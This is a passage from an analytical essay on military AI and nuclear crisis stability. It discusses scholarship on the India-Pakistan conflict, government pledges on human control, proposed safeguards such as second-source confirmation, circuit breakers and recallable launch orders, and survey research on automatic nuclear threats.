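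The opposite view is that better information kept the conflict small. In *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, Sareen (2025) argues that Indian AI was "pivotal" in speeding up decisions, limiting casualties and avoiding uncontrolled escalation. Sareen relies heavily on press and official reports, and repeats India's claim that its air assets suffered no significant damage, which is hard to reconcile with the probable loss of several aircraft. Sareen also found no conclusive evidence that Pakistan used AI widely in combat. If Pakistan limited its attacks without such tools, AI cannot fully explain why the conflict stayed small.

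Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, argues more carefully that surveillance and precise long-range weapons let India punish Pakistan while choosing its targets narrowly. Without precise weapons, an army cannot limit an attack to a single building. But Ladwig attributes much of the restraint to political limits. On the first day, India did not attack Pakistan's air defences, apparently to avoid killing soldiers, which exposed Indian aircraft. Ladwig also found that drones shortened the time for decisions, so the same technology could make an attack easier to limit and harder to assess.

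The other side may also not see a precise attack as limited. Ladwig writes that India avoided targets close to Pakistan's nuclear forces. By contrast, ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* reports SIPRI's warning that strikes on "nuclear-related military infrastructure", combined with disinformation, risked turning the conflict into a nuclear crisis. Nur Khan is in one sense an ordinary air base, but it lies near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. An Indian officer could have exact coordinates for a hangar there and still misjudge how Pakistan's leaders would interpret a strike on it.

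The case for better information is therefore strongest for choosing and hitting targets after a government has decided to attack. The warning about speed applies most to officers facing an incoming missile or drone. India's forces are now extending AI to earlier decisions, where forecasting what Pakistan will do next is much harder than finding a radar. Sahni expected a military language model to be ready by about April 2026. In August 2026 the head of the air force said the service was using predictive AI to forecast scenarios, according to Webindia123's *IAF turning to predictive AI and digital twins* (2026).

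### Pakistan's argument for delay

Ahmed, Yaakub and Javed (2026), in *Escalation by Algorithm, Restraint by Architecture*, argue that Pakistan deliberately builds restraint into its military AI. They describe "latency as doctrine", in which the armed forces keep delays and human checks in a process that software could complete faster. Pakistan has no published national doctrine for military AI, so they looked for these limits in procurement manuals, statements to the United Nations and interviews with 15 officers, engineers, academics and advisers. They also argue that a weaker state has good reason to be careful, because other countries would punish it for an AI mistake more severely than they would a great power.

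The argument is plausible, and Pakistan has also called for binding international limits on autonomous weapons. But a country that is behind in a technology benefits when everyone agrees to use less of it. Many of the people interviewed worked in or with Pakistan's defence establishment, and the researchers reached them through trusted introductions. Some of the interviews took place in May 2025, when interviewees had strong reason to contrast Pakistani caution with Indian recklessness. A manual that requires human approval also does not show how long an officer spends on that approval during an attack.

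Restraint will be tested when Pakistan can afford faster systems. It has said it will buy 40 Chinese stealth fighters, and China has offered it new air defence missiles and radar aircraft, according to South Asian Voices. India has declared that it will treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war, so Pakistani commanders may expect less warning of an attack. Pakistan's policy of allowing early nuclear use against a conventional attack adds to the pressure to identify incoming weapons quickly. A deliberate two-minute delay would have taken more than half the time that the Indian missile spent over Pakistan in 2022.

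## Rules and procedures that could preserve a pause

Pakistan's claim that it builds delays into its military AI is hard to check, but other governments have made written commitments. Nearly all of these concern the person who makes the final decision, and few cover the warnings and reports that person receives.

### What governments have promised

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding, and Shanahan (2025), a retired American general who once ran Project Maven, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that it is unclear whether later governments will build on it. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call the agreement a valuable first step but say much work remains. Britain, France and the United States made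 a similar promise in a United Nations paper in 2022, without mentioning AI. Russia, India and Pakistan are not parties to either statement.

The United States has also made promises, two of which Hays (2026) quotes in *On the Precipice*. The 2025 defence act says that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, went further and promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Because it includes "informing", his promise covers warnings as well as launches. But it would still be kept if the human simply forwarded what a program had written.

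For other weapons, the main American rule is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government calls "appropriate" a flexible term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the right level depends on what the weapon does, how much time there is and how the weapon might fail. Some flexibility is sensible, because a crew defending a ship against a missile cannot deliberate for an hour, but it could also let an army in a hurry call 20 seconds per name appropriate.

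CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, so that the directive would cover the targeting software it now leaves out. The Pentagon could make this change when it next updates the directive. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave it 90 days to do so and required a review every year. The memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase about appropriate human judgment into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. If the bill became law, the phrase would be harder for the Pentagon to change than it is in a directive, but it would still be just as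 vague.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an international text that the United States launched in 2023, deals directly with automation bias. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand what a system can and cannot do, and to reduce the risk that they trust it too readily. Dozens of states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not binding. Shanahan notes that a draft also included a call for human control over nuclear decisions, but that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

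In November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Decisions require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents. The parties instead assigned a group of government experts to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A campaign group counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Even a strict treaty might not have changed what happened with the school at Minab or the Chinese ship, because people made the decisions in both cases.

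### Why a person at the end is not enough

A rule that a human must give the final order would not have changed the outcome on *Vincennes*, where a human captain gave it. If a false report convinces a president that missiles are on their way, the president can still choose freely how to respond, but the choice will be based on an attack that does not exist.

Shanahan counts automated launch authority among the gravest risks of AI, but thinks experts understand it well and governments could prohibit it fairly easily. He saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its launch decisions. AI's indirect influence on a leader's information is harder to notice. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. AI in any of these could influence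 a leader who does not know it is there. For example, a chatbot might help to draft a routine assessment that a nuclear planner reads a week later.

Small chances of error also add up. Suppose a warning passes through four programs, which filter the sensor data, combine the sources, write a summary and list the options. If each program introduces a serious, unnoticed error in one case in 100, about 4 per cent of warnings will reach the leader with at least one such error. With 20 programs, the figure is 18 per cent. The leader sees only the list of options, which looks just as tidy when there has been an error.

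### Confirming an alarm from a second source

One remedy is a rule that nobody may report an attack as confirmed until a different kind of sensor also detects it. In 1983 this would have turned one of Petrov's stated reasons, the lack of any confirmation, into a standing order. Even a duty officer who trusted the computer completely would have had to follow it.

A strict version of the rule would hold the alarm at the satellite centre until the radars had reported. A milder version would send it up at once, marked as coming from a single source, and forbid only irreversible steps. The milder version is better for nuclear warning because leaders can wake up, reach a telephone and gather advisers while they wait for the radars. Its weakness is that the mark can be lost when people pass the warning on. In the case of the Chinese ship, the analyst turned a chatbot's answer into a standard report,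 and its readers saw no such mark.

AI could make the check faster. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that compares the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, and software that looks for odd readings from a failing sensor. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Such tools should reduce the number of false alarms, but not all of them provide a second source of evidence. In 1983, a program that compared heat signatures would have examined the same sunlight that caused the false alarm, and one that looked for broken sensors might have found nothing, because the sensor was accurately recording a very bright light.

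The drawback is missed or late warnings. If radar misses one real attack in 20, as in the earlier example, a strict rule would hold back 5 per cent of true satellite warnings until the first explosions. An enemy who knew the rule would also have a reason to attack the radars first.

For written intelligence, a second source means the original documents or newer information. A rule requiring one would probably have stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship before any aircraft took off. It might also have saved the school at Minab if the reviewer had looked at a recent photograph. The later changes to Maven are a step toward such a rule. It would not have helped Naravane, because nobody doubted that there were tanks below Rechin La.

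### Slowing down when the data look strange

Designers could also make software delay by default when its inputs look unlike anything in its tests. It would withhold its recommendation, show the officer the raw data and start a waiting period. Such a delay would have suited the missile that India launched by accident in 2022, which changed course and came alone. Pakistan did not retaliate, but a built-in delay would have relied less on the judgment of whoever was on duty.

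No warning system has ever recorded a real nuclear attack, so software that delays whenever it detects something new would also delay during one. The waiting period therefore has to end after a fixed time, and it should apply only to actions that can wait.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* takes a related idea from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by more than 9 per cent in about five minutes, partly because trading programs kept reacting to each other. Exchanges then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in an individual share when its price moves too quickly. A military circuit breaker would measure escalation by the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. If the measure rose too fast, AI systems on every side would pause or scale back attacks but keep their surveillance running. Treaties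 would require states to install the circuit breaker.

The article acknowledges that nobody controls a battlefield the way an exchange controls its own market, that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the circuit breaker, and that defenders might lose ground during the pause. It argues that preventing a larger war is worth some local defeats.

Kargil suggests that a breaker could do serious harm. Pakistan's soldiers quietly occupied about 130 outposts over several weeks, which might never have triggered it. India's air attacks were a sudden and obvious escalation, so they could have triggered it and frozen the war with the intruders still on the ridges. States would also struggle to check each other's compliance, because a programmer can remove a software limit overnight. A government could still put such a limit on its own systems, which would at least stop them from responding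 to each other faster than its officers could follow.

### A nuclear response that a president can recall

Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, applies delay to the hardest case, in which a president has only a few minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Winnefeld, an admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expects that the president would very probably be unsure whether the warning was real. The president may then fail to respond to a true attack or launch missiles, which cannot be recalled, at a country that has not attacked.

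Winnefeld's third option is to "decide under attack". The president orders a response immediately, but submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles carry it out only after a few hours. If no warheads arrive, the president cancels the order. If the attack is real and the president dies, the response goes ahead. An enemy that knows about this arrangement therefore gains less by killing the president or destroying the communications system. A president who was certain could still order an immediate launch.

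The response could still go ahead by mistake if a false warning led the president to order it and the president or the whole command system then failed before anyone could cancel it. Winnefeld considers this combination extremely unlikely. That is right if the failures are independent, but they might have a common cause. A cyberattack that created a false warning could also cut the communications the president needed to cancel the response. Even so, accepting a small chance that the order can't be cancelled is much better than launching a missile that nobody can recall.

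Under the proposal, a real attack would also probably destroy many land-based missiles in their silos. The United States can accept that loss because its submarines should survive. Pakistan relies mainly on aircraft and land-based missiles, so it could lose far more of its arsenal by waiting several hours. In 1983, a similar Soviet arrangement would have given the leaders hours rather than minutes to learn that the radars had detected nothing. It would not have helped on B-59, where the captain had no contact with Moscow.

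### Consent and refusal

Another safeguard is to require more than one person's consent, and the special officer who travelled with each Soviet nuclear torpedo is a model for this. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, combines this requirement with a right of subordinates to refuse orders on narrow grounds, such as illegality. Commanders readily accept coded orders and protection against hackers, which strengthen their control, but they tend to resist consent requirements and a right of refusal because these restrict it. Such restrictions usually need the commander's agreement.

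Automation makes the question more urgent because it can remove the people who might refuse an order. In one emerging arrangement, a pilot directs several armed drones instead of human wingmen. A wingman could question an order or hesitate, but the drones carry it out. If layers of software later direct groups of drones, one bad order at the top could spread through a whole force. Torges proposes extending the old checks to automated forces, so that an attack by a large force still requires several parties to agree.

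A right to object only to illegal orders is too narrow for many of the cases in this history. An order to shell Chinese tanks would probably have been legal, and Captain Rogers believed he was defending his ship. An officer also needs to be able to object that nobody has checked the evidence. Armies would accept a right to demand one specific check more easily than a right to refuse outright. When the officer on *Vincennes* suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers only raised a hand. A rule requiring someone to answer such a doubt could have led an officer to spend a few seconds reading the altitude readout, which showed the aircraft climbing.

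Every person with a veto can also block a lawful order or a true warning. In the earlier calculation, three independent reviewers stopped 27 per cent of true warnings. An enemy might bribe or deceive someone who holds a veto. A government may also fear that rivals will doubt its threats if they think its officers might refuse orders.

Protection for officers who question an alarm must also cover those who turn out to be wrong. If only those who were right escape punishment, others will expect their safety to depend on luck. The inquiry into Petrov's conduct found fault with his logbook even though he had correctly doubted the alarm. An inquiry could instead judge an officer by the information available at the time and treat a reasonable request for a check as part of the job.

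### Distance and hotlines

Armies can also gain time by keeping weapons further apart. Tanks driving at 15 kilometres an hour need 80 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, so if India and China had kept tanks that far from the passes, Naravane would have had more than an hour even if the Chinese had driven at full speed. The 1996 ban on opening fire limits what soldiers may do near the line rather than how close they may come.

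Both kinds of limit have drawbacks. The ban on guns may have made it seem safer to start the fight at Galwan. If both sides withdraw the same distance, the side with the better road can return sooner, as Chinese reinforcements did in June 2020. An army that gives up high ground to create a buffer may also have to fight to get it back. Distance adds little time against missiles, since a BrahMos covers 100 kilometres in less than two minutes.

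AI could make such limits easier to keep. At Galwan, cameras and software could have checked from a distance whether the Chinese had removed their post, without bringing two angry groups of men together. But the two governments would still have to agree on what the pictures showed, and each might fear that the other was using the cameras to plan an attack.

A hotline requires less commitment. Major General Liu's message at Rechin La committed the two armies only to a meeting. India and Pakistan could use a hotline for accidents. A 2005 agreement requires them to announce ballistic missile tests but does not cover cruise missiles such as BrahMos. When India accidentally launched a BrahMos in 2022, an automatic call within two minutes would have left Pakistan about five minutes to take the accident into account. Pakistani officers would have had to decide whether to believe the call, since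 an attacker could also claim that the first missile was a mistake. Both sides would also need a way to verify callers, since a general's voice can now be faked.

### Showing where a warning came from

Officers can question a report more easily if they can see the evidence behind it. A display could show the age of each piece of information, whether a person or a program produced it, and how many of the sources are independent. On *Vincennes*, the label "F-14" might have read "military code received once, possibly from the airport". At Minab, displaying the date of the last check might have prompted somebody to look again.

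Shanahan wants American leaders to insist that anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment supporting nuclear options says so. This would take little effort, and it would have helped with the Chinese ship. But the label would stop being useful if every report carried it, which could happen within a few years. Readers would learn more from a note saying which conclusions came from the software and whether anyone had compared them with the original intercepts.

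More information does not always improve a decision. The Australian cadets hardly used the labels they were shown, a crowded screen takes time to read, and a figure such as "87 per cent" can look more exact than the evidence behind it.

Training should therefore include deliberate errors. Instructors could insert false reports into routine work and see who catches them, which would give officers some experience of failures in a system that rarely fails. Instructors must keep these exercises well away from live systems. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Individual units can begin some of this work. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, offers five draft procedures for AI targeting, since the formal ones have yet to appear.

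### How to spend five minutes

All of these checks need time, which AI can free up by speeding up analysis. Suppose a commander has ten minutes between a warning and the last moment to respond, and software cuts the time needed to analyse the warning from six minutes to one. The table shows two ways to use the five minutes saved.

| Minutes spent on | Without AI | With AI, used for checking | With AI, used to strike sooner |
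|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing the warning | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking other sources | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Deciding and sending the order | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 5 |

A second sensor that needs four minutes can report in time only in the middle column. In the earlier example with the better warning machine, an alarm had a 49 per cent chance of being real, and an empty radar screen cut this to about 5 per cent. In the middle column, the commander could see the radar result before deciding. In the other two columns, the commander would still be acting on the 49 per cent chance, and in the last column would act five minutes earlier.

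The software is the same in both AI columns. Doctrine, the orders and habits an army establishes beforehand, determines which column applies. An army could order that nobody release a weapon before the ninth minute unless a second source has confirmed the attack, or it could order a strike as soon as the analysis is ready. Cotton has said that Strategic Command will use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions, which is compatible with either order.

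Keeping the extra time also depends on the opponent's plans. If one side shows that it can strike in five minutes, the other may plan to respond in five. Each then has a five-minute window. If analysis takes one minute and the decision takes three, one minute remains for checking, the same as before either side bought the software. A commander who wants to keep the extra minutes must persuade the other side that they will be used for checking.

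Software cannot make a missile rise above the horizon, where radar can detect it, any sooner. Five extra minutes would have let Petrov call more people, but it would still have been too early for radar to help.

### When waiting is worth the cost

A simple formula shows when a delay makes sense. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss from waiting if it is, F the harm from acting if it is false, and d the chance that waiting will expose a false alarm. Ignoring the chance that the new information is itself misleading, waiting is better when:

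(1 − p) × d × F > p × L

If no new information can arrive, waiting only adds risk. This is the best argument against a fixed delay, which would not by itself have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship. A useful rule therefore specifies what the officer must find out during the delay and lets the officer act once that is known.

The formula also shows why the same army might wait in a crisis but not in a war. Suppose an alarm is as likely to be real as false, and a second sensor will almost certainly expose a false one. Waiting is then worthwhile whenever a mistaken attack would do more harm than the delay. It easily would if the mistake would start a nuclear war and the delay would mean losing some missiles. In a war, an officer may be 90 per cent sure that a vehicle is a launcher about to fire, and a second look may have only an even chance of exposing a mistake. A mistaken attack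 would then have to be 18 times as harmful as a delay to justify waiting. Some mistakes are that harmful, but soldiers under the launcher's fire would understandably object to a rule that treated every mistake that way.

Waiting led to deaths at Kargil, and it could also leave a country without the forces it needs to deter another attack. Both losses are part of L, and governments can reduce them in advance with submarines that are hard to find, shelters, dispersed aircraft and backup communications. These measures are expensive, but without them a rule requiring delay may fail in the first serious crisis because officers will consider it suicidal.

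An enemy can also exploit a known delay by attacking just before the waiting period ends, jamming the second sensor, or advancing in steps too small to count as an alarm. Keeping the delay secret prevents some of this, but a secret delay can't reassure the other side. Governments could state publicly that they will wait for confirmation, while keeping the exact times and sensors secret. They should also allow an officer to act sooner against weapons that are visibly hitting their targets.

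### The case for automatic threats

Some strategists want to remove the pause. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader might make it believable by handing the decision to a machine that would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

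They tested the idea on British voters and politicians. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Everyone first read a vague warning. In some versions, Putin then explicitly threatened a nuclear attack but kept the decision to launch for himself. In others, he announced that an AI system would automatically launch at least one nuclear weapon if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. These versions also said British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

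In a survey of 800 members of the public, respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automatic than when Putin controlled it. The share strongly opposed to defying the threat rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automatic threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

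The 117 members of parliament reacted differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent under either explicit threat, yet were about 9 points less willing to defy the automatic one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when the threat was automatic, or thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down. Each politician read both versions, which may have made the contrast seem more important than it would in a real crisis, though the researchers cite evidence that this kind of design gives similar results to others.

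The finding is concerning, but it is weak evidence that an automatic threat would work. A real government could not easily prove that its system was on, or that nobody could turn it off. Survey respondents also had no allies to consult and no forces of their own to alert. In the first survey, explicit nuclear threats of both kinds made the public more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons, so the threatening country could end up facing a stronger opponent.

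The greatest drawback is the risk of a mistaken launch. If such a system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and remains on during a 60-day crisis, it has about a 6 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon by mistake. Respondents in the first public survey rated the risk of an accidental launch 13 points higher with automation, although the politicians' ratings did not differ significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend these systems, but they warn that some leaders may want them, partly because a threat can work immediately while the drawbacks take years to appear.

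Even the Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter kept a person in the launch process. If it detected signs of a nuclear explosion and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. The system was meant to guarantee retaliation even if the leaders died, which could reduce the pressure on them to launch early. An AI system that attacks when it detects an aircraft would have the opposite effect, because nobody could question whether the aircraft was really there before the attack.

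### Rehearsing a crisis beforehand

AI may be more useful before a crisis than during one. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that the Pentagon simulate how conflicts escalate and test whether measures such as circuit breakers would stop the escalation. Software could run thousands of variations and find combinations of moves that planners had missed. Indian planners might have used such simulations in August 2020 to explore how China would respond to losing the heights.

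Planners can check such results without time pressure, ask experts why a simulated opponent behaved as it did, and discard results that make no sense. They would need to do this because language models have given inconsistent advice on nuclear crises. Agahi also points out that AI may be good at detecting a launch without understanding the political context that explains it.

The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Soviet officials gave it selective information that mostly confirmed their fears, and its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983. Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert that autumn, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.
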